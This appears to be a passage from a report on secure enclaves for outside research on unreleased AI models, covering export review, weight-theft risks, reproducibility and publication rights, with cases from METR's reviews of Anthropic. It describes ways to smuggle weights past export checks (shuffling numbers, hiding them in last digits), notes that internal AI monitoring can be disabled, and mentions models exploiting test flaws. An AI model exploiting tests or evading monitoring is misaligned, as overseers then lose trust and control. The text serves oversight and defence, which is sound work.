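Suppose the researcher studying evaluation awareness has finished her analysis and submits an export request that lists every file and explains why she needs it. The explanation helps the reviewer judge how much she needs to export. If her paper discusses 50 features of a dictionary, for example, she doesn't need the other 131,022. Software then compares each file's size with her remaining budget and its format with a list of permitted formats. It has to open the file to check the format, because anyone can rename a file.

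A reviewer examines whatever passes these checks and may ask the researcher questions. The reviewer then releases each file, refuses it or sends it back for changes. The airlock logs the request, the decision and the reasons, and keeps a copy of what left. Kavianpour and colleagues were told that 13 of 19 environments kept such copies. If the reviewer refuses a file, the researcher can appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision.

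Every possible reviewer has a conflict of interest. The developer knows best which facts about the model are secret, but it may want to suppress an embarrassing finding. Requiring it to name the secret that an export would reveal would make suppression harder. The host that runs the enclave may care less about the finding, but it may depend on the developer's business and may not know the model well enough to recognise a leak. An independent checker has a reason to be too strict, because it would be blamed for a leak, while a needless refusal would hurt the researchers instead. If developers choose and pay the checker, it also has a reason to please them.

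Some health environments let researchers, or people they appoint, check exports. *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes a system in which a project's chief investigator usually appoints the person who approves its exports. *The challenges of replication* describes the GMCR, where a second analyst must check all results, but no technical barrier enforces the rule. NHS England uses an independent team to check exports. For an enclave, the best arrangement is probably an independent checker who hears the developer's objections but makes the decision.

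### What reviewers find and miss

Health environments have established rules for tables and graphs. All 22 operators required each figure to represent a minimum number of people, often five or ten. Fifteen knew of no gaps in their export checks, but this is weak evidence that the checks work, because a reviewer who misses a leak rarely learns of it. The others mentioned gaps involving screenshots, human error and unfamiliar file types. Researchers can also hide data in white text on a white page or in a document's undo history.

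Files can contain confidential data even when nobody is trying to hide it. Baragilly, Topham and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying patient-level data risks in trusted research environments*, used artificial patients to recreate three cases from PIONEER, a health-data centre in Birmingham:

- A researcher saved a model's performance figures in Python's "pickle" format, which stores whole objects from the computer's memory. The file also contained the patient data used for training.
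- A report in the form of a web page had complete spreadsheets embedded in it as encoded text.
- A small classifier, a support vector machine, kept some of its training examples as part of the model. The researchers had rescaled the patients' values, but averages elsewhere in the same request were enough to reverse this.

PIONEER removed the patient data before releasing anything, so these are cases that reviewers caught. They don't show how many others got through. Reviewers sometimes looked more closely at unusually large files, but the classifier took up only kilobytes. Baragilly and colleagues recommend exporting plain text and banning pickle files where possible. An enclave could go further by copying only the approved values into a new file, leaving behind anything else in the original.

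### Tests for trained models

A trained model is much harder to check than a table. Five of the 22 operators allowed researchers to export AI models, while eight prohibited it. In *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)*, Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021) drew on interviews covering 20 environments and found no mature processes or tools for checking models. They warn that a model may be unsafe to export even if a checker sees nothing revealing in it. The two papers share authors and probably many of the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

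SACRO-ML, a free software package, tries to fill this gap. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes checks before and after training. Before training, the package warns researchers about risky settings. For example, a decision tree sorts people into groups, and the usual default allows a group of one, so the finished tree may describe a single patient. Each environment sets its own limits in a file that researchers can't edit.

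Once the model is trained, SACRO-ML runs attacks on it. One type, membership inference, uses the model's behaviour to guess whether a particular person's record was in the training data. SACRO-ML includes a leading version of this attack and a worst-case version trained on records whose membership is known. Another attack hides one fact about a person and tests whether the model helps to fill it in more often for people in the training data than for others. SACRO-ML then writes a report for the reviewer.

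An attack may fail only because it was too weak. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) reports that one attack on an image model identified 12.9 per cent of the training records when the testers had trained 64 other models for comparison. With eight comparison models, it identified 9.2 or 2.7 per cent, depending on a statistical detail. The same model could therefore look several times safer if the tester had a small computing budget.

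Brännvall and colleagues want testers to report each test's detection limit, the smallest leak it would reliably find. Suppose a test examines 1,000 training records and wrongly flags one record in 1,000. It will flag one on average even if the model leaks nothing, so only four or more flags would stand out from chance. About seven records must be exposed for the test to have a 95 per cent chance of flagging at least four, assuming it detects every exposed record. If it detects only one in ten, about 68 must be exposed.

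Practice in late 2026 still falls short of this. In draft guidelines published in July, the European Data Protection Board asks organisations to document their tests but doesn't say how to validate them. Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health data, has applicants who want to export a model fill in a 28-question form. Only one question is about whether they have tested the model against attacks.

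### Why these tests don't protect secret weights

SACRO-ML uses tests such as membership inference to measure what a model reveals about the people in its training data. In an enclave for AI research, the secret is the model itself, so a model that passed every test could still be the worst possible export, because the file would contain the weights. Even a serious privacy breach, such as an answer that repeats a stranger's medical history word for word, would reveal almost nothing about the weights.

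The rules for releasing tables of patient data don't carry over to model internals. An average over ten patients hides each patient fairly well, but averaged activations can be as useful as single ones to someone solving for a weight matrix. A reviewer can also recognise a patient's record on sight, whereas a column of weights looks like a legitimate probe.

One advantage of an enclave is that its software can compare each export with the weights. Kavianpour and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for patient data, though none of the environments whose staff they interviewed routinely used one. The software could measure how similar a probe's 8,192 numbers are to each of the 8.5 million lists of that length in the example model's weights. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best match for a random list would score about 0.06. A column copied from the weights would score 1, even if someone had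 multiplied every number by the same amount.

Legitimate probes may score well above 0.06 because they detect directions that the model's weights also use. The developer would therefore have to set the alarm threshold using legitimate probes. A thief could defeat the comparison by shuffling the exported numbers in a secret order. The comparison would catch accidents and careless theft, but to stop a competent thief, the enclave itself still needs to train the probe.

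### Giving the export to a red team

A better equivalent of SACRO-ML's attacks would be to give a red team (people who attack a system to test it) the proposed export, everything that has already left the enclave, and whatever the public knows about the model. A second team would get the same material without the proposed export. The difference between their results would estimate how much the export adds to what an attacker could already do.

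If *W* is a true weight matrix and *R* is the team's reconstruction, a simple measure of error is

*e* = |*W* − *R*|² / |*W*|²,

where |·|² means the sum of the squared entries. A perfect copy scores 0, and a guess of zero for every weight scores 1. If the weights behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, reaching an error of *e* takes at least ½ log₂(1/*e*) bits of information per weight. An error of 0.25 takes 1 bit per weight, or 8.4 MB for one of the example model's square matrices.

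Some exports are therefore too small to need a red-team test. No attacker could use a 16 KB probe to reduce the error on one matrix from 1 to below 0.997. The 164 MB of activations used to train the probe is larger than the matrix, so the formula does not guarantee that the error would stay high, and a red team would be worth the expense.

Error in the reconstructed weights can understate the damage, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. So the enclave should also put the reconstructed part into the model and measure how well the model still works. For exports that might help with distillation, it could use the comparison of student models described earlier.

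The enclave has to calculate these scores because the red team mustn't see the true weights. But exact scores would reveal those weights. The team could change one number in its reconstruction, see how much *e* changed, and work out the true weight. The enclave should therefore report only a broad band, such as "above 0.9", and limit the number of attempts. Using a public model of similar design instead would avoid this problem and let the team see exactly where its reconstruction went wrong.

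The red team's methods need testing too. Brännvall and colleagues recommend trying a test on cases with a known leak. The developer could hide a column of weights in a practice export, first unchanged, then rescaled, then spread through the last digits of other numbers. If the team missed all three, finding nothing in a real export would be weak evidence that the export was safe.

Testing every file this way would be too slow, so the enclave could test each type of export and reuse the result until the model or the file format changed. A stronger attack might appear after the files have left, when nobody can get them back. To allow for this, the developer could give the red team more help than a real thief would have, such as the true weights of the neighbouring layers. This would test the export against a better-informed thief, but someone with a better method might still succeed where the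 red team failed.

### Reviewing a mixed request

Suppose the researcher asks to export four items from an unreleased model: a results table, 200 transcripts, her probe and a dictionary for the same layer. Each transcript has 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. The developer has published the model's width but keeps its depth and reasoning secret. The project may export up to 100 MB.

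| Item | Size | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Results table | Under 1 KB | Release after removing the layer numbers |
| 200 transcripts | 0.2 MB of answers and 2.1 MB of reasoning | Release safe answers, with full reasoning for 20 |
| Probe | 16 KB | Release after the enclave retrains it |
| Dictionary | 4.3 GB | Refuse, but release the 50 features discussed in the paper |

The table gives the probe's accuracy at several layers, the last labelled "layer 80". The reviewer asks the researcher to give each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth instead. The enclave then recalculates the scores from its logs.

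The reviewer reads all 200 answers. Four contain working instructions for an attack on a computer network, so she replaces them with short descriptions. She wants to show that the model's reasoning often didn't mention a test when the probe detected that the model was aware of one. Twenty examples are enough, and they stay within the limit of 50 traces per project suggested earlier. She chooses ten, and the enclave picks the other ten at random so that readers don't see only her best cases.

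The probe poses little risk once the enclave has trained it, since the model's width is already public.

The dictionary far exceeds the project's export budget, and nobody can check its 2.1 billion numbers by eye. A thief could use a file of that size to smuggle out 43 per cent of a 10 GB compressed copy of the model. The 50 features take up only 1.6 MB. The enclave should keep the full dictionary inside, where approved colleagues can search it.

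The approved items total about 2 MB. The reviewer also has to consider them together. For example, if the results table had listed the strength of every active feature at every token, anyone who obtained the dictionary could have used it to reconstruct approximate activations from the table.

### Exports that reveal more together

Kavianpour and colleagues give an example from health research. A table about 26 patients may be safe to release, and so may a later table about 27, but comparing them can reveal facts about the extra patient. The same subtraction exposed the score for prompt 58. PIONEER's support vector machine shows that a single request can also contain the pieces.

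The pieces of a harmful export could come from different teams. One team might export the inputs to a weight matrix in March, and another the outputs for the same text in June, without either doing anything wrong. The airlock therefore needs a register of where in the model each export came from, which prompts produced it and who received it.

Reviewers can't compare a new request with every combination of old ones. After 1,000 exports, the next one can form 1,000 pairs and almost 500,000 groups of three with earlier exports. Setting rules that make dangerous combinations impossible is more practical, such as allowing activations to be exported from only one place in the model. Software can enforce such rules across all projects, and reviewers can concentrate on requests for exceptions.

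### Delay and automated review

A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about five hours for the 200 answers in the mixed request and another five for the 20 reasoning traces. With the other checks, the request might take two working days. Ten projects that each sent one like it every month would therefore occupy one reviewer full-time. Reading the reasoning in all 200 transcripts would take about 50 hours.

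Some health environments control this workload by charging for frequent exports or limiting their number. One allowed student projects only two releases. But a limit on requests encourages researchers to save up files and submit them all at once, which makes each review harder.

UK Biobank, a British store of volunteers' health data, had no airlock when its data appeared for sale on a Chinese website in April 2026. Its platform restricted downloads of participants' data, but researchers could download their results without anyone checking the files. UK Biobank (2026) reports that people had altered the data before exporting it. The organisation closed the platform, and Collins (2026) told researchers in *UKB-RAP* that it planned to reopen in stages from September, at first with no downloads, then with a limited manual check, and by early 2027 with an automated one.

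UK Biobank's tender notice for the automated check, *"Airlock" Output Checking System OCS Decision Engine Development Partner* (2026), says manual checking is costly, offers no failsafe and couldn't cope with the platform's number of users. Researchers had published about 5,000 papers using UK Biobank data in the previous year. The planned software will rate each export red, amber or green according to how much it seems to disclose. It will also score each researcher's credibility, which will affect how people review the amber cases.

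The credibility score might not have helped in April. In two of the three listings, the seller or exporter was an unregistered person using a registered researcher's account. A good score for the account's owner could have made the theft easier. An enclave should base export decisions mainly on the file, and use a researcher's record only to decide who needs extra checks.

None of the operators Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed believed software could replace human reviewers yet, and only two used automated tools to check exports. Measured error rates for people or software are hard to find. The tender notice gives none, and Kavianpour and colleagues call manual checks error-prone without saying how often they fail.

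Even a good automated check would produce mostly false alarms if theft is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains stolen data, and the software catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest requests. Reviewers would have to check about 55 honest requests for every real theft the software caught, and they might get used to approving whatever it flagged. Language models could read transcripts faster, but a transcript might contain instructions meant to mislead the model.

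A developer could measure how often hidden weights get past review by adding test requests that contain them to the normal queue, without telling reviewers which requests are tests. If reviewers and software together caught all of 20 such requests, the developer could be 95 per cent confident only that they catch at least 86 per cent of similar ones. For the developer to be equally confident that they catch at least 95 per cent, they would have to catch 59 in a row.

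## Whether restricted findings can be reproduced and published

Researchers have to publish findings whose evidence mostly stays in the enclave. For the mixed request described above, the researcher must persuade readers with the 2 MB that was released, since they will never see the 4.3 GB dictionary or most of the model's reasoning. Those readers may have three different questions, and answering each requires different exports.

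| What the reader wants to know | What has to leave the enclave | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the stated code run on the stated model? | The result, a signed attestation, and hashes of the weights, code and prompts (a few KB) | Whether the code measures what the paper claims |
| Would another team get the same result? | Only the other team's result, if it works inside; otherwise answers and perhaps activations | Whether both teams made the same mistake |
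| Does the finding hold for other models? | The method, including prompts, labels and training code | Whether the original result was right |

The prompts, labels and code usually come from the researcher, so publishing them reveals little about the model. Exceptions include code that describes the model's layers and prompts that the researcher found using its gradients.

### Signed results

An enclave can sign a result together with the attestation that identifies its software, and readers can check the signature on their own computers. If the prompts are secret, the researcher can still commit to them by publishing their hash. She could later show the prompts to a referee, who could use the hash to confirm that she hadn't changed them. She should add a long random number to the prompts before hashing them, because otherwise someone could hash likely prompts and look for a match.

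The signature doesn't show that customers use the same weights, unless the developer also proves that its public service runs a file with the same hash. It also doesn't rule out selective reporting, so the paper should state how many runs the enclave logged. The signature is still valid if the code has a bug. If the researcher studying evaluation awareness accidentally put the same sentences in her training and test sets, the enclave would sign an accuracy figure for her probe that was too high.

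### A second team and a frozen model

Another team could find a bug in the original researcher's code, especially if it wrote its own code from her description before looking at hers. The team could work in the same enclave with hardly any new exports, but the developer would have to agree to admit it. A developer that admits only friendly teams will get lenient checks.

The work can also take a lot of staff time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 estimating how fast the company's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with staff. A second team would need about 27 person-weeks to repeat this, and the staff might give different answers.

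A second team trying to reproduce a finding needs the version of the model that the first team used. A frozen copy of the example model takes up only 140 GB, but the enclave must also keep the software that ran it and a record of the chips and settings. Somebody has to guard the copy for as long as it exists.

A frozen copy helps a team check whether an old finding was right, but not whether it applies to the model now on sale. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, a finding about evaluation awareness might expire when the developer retrains the model or changes the instructions it gives the model before each conversation.

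### How close a repeat should come

A second team that repeats an experiment with the same model, prompts and seed may still get different results, because rounding differences between chips occasionally change a token. One changed token can alter everything the model writes after it, so its answers to many of the questions may be quite different.

With complete records of the hardware and software, the tolerance can often be zero, as Cankaya's exact reruns showed. Otherwise the teams have to allow for chance. If each collects *n* independent answers from a model that fails with probability *p*, the difference between their measured failure rates has a standard error of

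√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If the failure rate is 5 per cent and each team tests 1,000 answers, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is about 1 percentage point, so the rates should usually be within 2 points of each other. Requiring the repeat to fall within the original study's 95 per cent confidence interval, 3.6 to 6.4 per cent, would be a mistake. The repeat has sampling error too, and about one in six properly conducted repeats would fail that test.

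The formula can give too wide a tolerance when both teams use the same prompts. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 prompts always make the model fail and the others never do. Every repeat would then give a failure rate of exactly 5 per cent. The researcher can measure the right tolerance by running her test five times with different seeds and publishing all five scores, which together contain only about 50 bits. If the enclave rounds scores to whole percentages, she should widen the tolerance by one percentage point, because rounding can shift each team's score by up to half a point.

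Differences in how the teams set up the test can affect the result much more than chance does. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent. The playbook also describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long tasks at the limit of the model's ability would take a person. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when METR excluded successes obtained by exploiting flaws in the test. A team that couldn't see which successes METR had excluded might report about twice the lower figure, even if its arithmetic were correct.

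### Sealed evidence and open models

Some evidence, such as the reasoning of a model that the developer hasn't released, can't leave the enclave or be recreated elsewhere. The researcher could leave her transcripts sealed inside, publish their hash and let a journal's referee open them if a dispute arose. METR (2026) did something similar for a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, reading five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and assessing the redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies publish a redacted audit while giving the full one to their boards and, in some cases, regulators.

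Readers then have to trust the referee's judgment, which is a poor substitute for evidence when experts disagree. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't rest on opaque judgment, partly because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives her argument some support, because much of the evidence METR saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

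Even interpreting the benchmark scores took a lot of judgment. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before in METR's main analysis, while alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An enclave could rely less on one person's interpretation by admitting two referees who are likely to disagree and publishing both opinions.

Open-weight models allow a different kind of check, because nothing about them has to stay secret. The researcher could repeat her whole study on one and publish the activations, the probe and every transcript. Critics could then look for mistakes in her code. If she kept the settings for each model in a separate file, the enclave could run identical code on the closed model and sign the code's hash. Readers would then know that the code behind the secret result had survived public scrutiny.

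Reproducing a finding on an open model wouldn't show that the closed model behaves the same way. Smaller models may lack the evaluation awareness that Read and colleagues found in a large one, so failing to find it in a smaller open model would be weak evidence that the closed model lacks it. Finding it in four open models from different developers would be good evidence that the problem is common, but the claim about the closed model would still depend on the enclave's result. The open model should at least be about as capable as the closed one, which may mean waiting a few months for one to catch up.

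### Who approves publication

A researcher whose files have passed the airlock may still need permission to publish her paper. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company reviews and approves outside evaluators' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and includes contract excerpts that require written approval before publication.

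The excerpts treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with anything the evaluator creates by using the model. An evaluator who found a dangerous ability before release therefore couldn't publish even a score without permission. She would have more freedom after release, because one excerpt exempts non-commercial research based on the public version. The same excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

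METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have published work after OpenAI reviewed it. But the excerpts contain no deadline for the review, no list of permissible reasons for refusing publication and no appeal process. As far as they show, OpenAI would decide any dispute itself.

Terms for publishing findings have improved since the first evaluations of this kind. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, the evaluators who tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what they found. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to a METR passage quoted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also told readers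 that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six people, and Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

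A developer without a veto can still decide what is secret. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without undue influence on an audit's conclusions. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This might discipline a careless auditor, but it wouldn't by itself help a careful auditor if the developer redacted too much. Someone independent would need the power to overrule the developer, like the adjudicator Casper and colleagues suggested for access requests.

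### The examples missing from Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic shows how much withheld evidence can matter. The review concerned a company's documents rather than files from an enclave, but its readers faced the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that there was a low risk that its models would cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. It argues partly that safeguards would probably limit the harm, and an appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models.

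The public version states that this monitoring misses some use of AI agents and is simple to disable. Anthropic left out the specific weaknesses to keep them out of search engines and training data.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the report's argument on behalf of METR, using the internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or Anthropic's efforts to train the models to behave well. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

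Before the review came out, a reader of only the public version could have concluded that monitoring existed and had gaps, but she would probably have thought it better than it was. She could learn from the review that she had been too optimistic, but not by how much. If she had expected the monitoring to catch nine out of ten serious incidents, she couldn't tell whether to lower that to eight or to four. She also couldn't judge for herself whether the examples were typical.

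The review's main conclusion could hold despite this uncertainty because it depended mostly on the models' limited abilities, which outsiders can partly test on released models. As models become more capable, this argument will become less convincing, Anthropic will have to rely more on safeguards, and the missing examples will matter more to anyone deciding whether to believe the company.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. They did not have the deeper access that Anthropic announced that month. The review therefore gave readers a second interpretation of Anthropic's evidence, but no independent measurement of how well the monitoring worked. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

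### Removing a secret or removing a result

A developer with these rights can use them to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment. One way to tell which is to check whether a vaguer sentence could report the finding without the secret. Suppose an evaluator writes that a monitor misses commands hidden in a certain type of file. The developer could reasonably object that attackers could use this. The evaluator could instead write that the monitor missed four of ten staged attacks. If the developer deleted that sentence too, it would be removing a result, unless it could explain how the number alone would help an attacker.

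Most of the redactions in METR's November assessment seem to be of the more defensible kind. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. A competitor could plausibly use both. METR could still publish its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but readers couldn't check it.

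Anthropic's public statement on the same subject in August is harder to defend. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above 2 plausible. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. Anthropic could have acknowledged that uncertainty in a short phrase that revealed very little to competitors.

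METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR has published other unwelcome findings about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. It released both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, with an appendix listing the differences. Such cases show that criticism can be published, but not how often it goes unpublished, because a review that a developer vetoed might never become public. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

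A developer can also cancel work before it produces a result. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR hadn't yet reached a conclusion, so there was nothing to redact. Readers know about the check only because METR reported the cancellation.

### What a paper should disclose

In its playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the claim they test, the exact system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks for misleading results. It allows security and confidentiality to limit these details, and doesn't ask evaluators to list what they left out for confidentiality. METR's agreement with Anthropic went further by letting METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted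 material.

A paper based on work in an enclave could combine the two. For the mixed request, the researcher's statement might look like this:

| Item | What she would write |
|---|---|
| Exports refused | The complete dictionary, and the reasoning in 180 of 200 transcripts |
| Precision limits | Accuracy rounded to whole percentages; layers given as percentages of the model's depth |
| Budgets | 2 MB used of 100 MB; 200 answers used of 1,000; 20 reasoning traces used of 50 |
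| Reviewer | The reviewer's name and employer, who paid, and whether anyone appealed |
| Changes made | Descriptions in place of four answers; no changes to the conclusions |
| Work stopped | None |
| Effect on the findings | Readers can check the 50 features discussed, but can't search for better explanations |

The last row is the most useful to a reader, because the size of a refused file is a poor guide to its importance. The missing reasoning traces, for example, hardly matter if the paper's claim is only that the model sometimes fails to mention a test, since ten good examples would establish that. If the claim is that this happens in 70 per cent of cases, the enclave should release a count for all 200 transcripts and let a referee check the grading inside.

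A paper should also report when a developer refused nothing. Otherwise readers can't distinguish an unrestricted study from one whose author wasn't allowed to mention the restrictions.

Describing a restriction can itself reveal sensitive information. METR found certain redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. In such cases the researcher can at least name the conclusion that depends on the missing evidence and state how confident she is in it with and without that evidence. An exact export budget can hint at the model's size, so the developer should set a round number.

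The researcher needs the right to publish this statement before she starts work, since it will be harder to negotiate once she has a result that the developer dislikes. OpenAI's contract excerpts make the terms of the agreement confidential, so an evaluator bound by them might need permission even to reveal her query budget.
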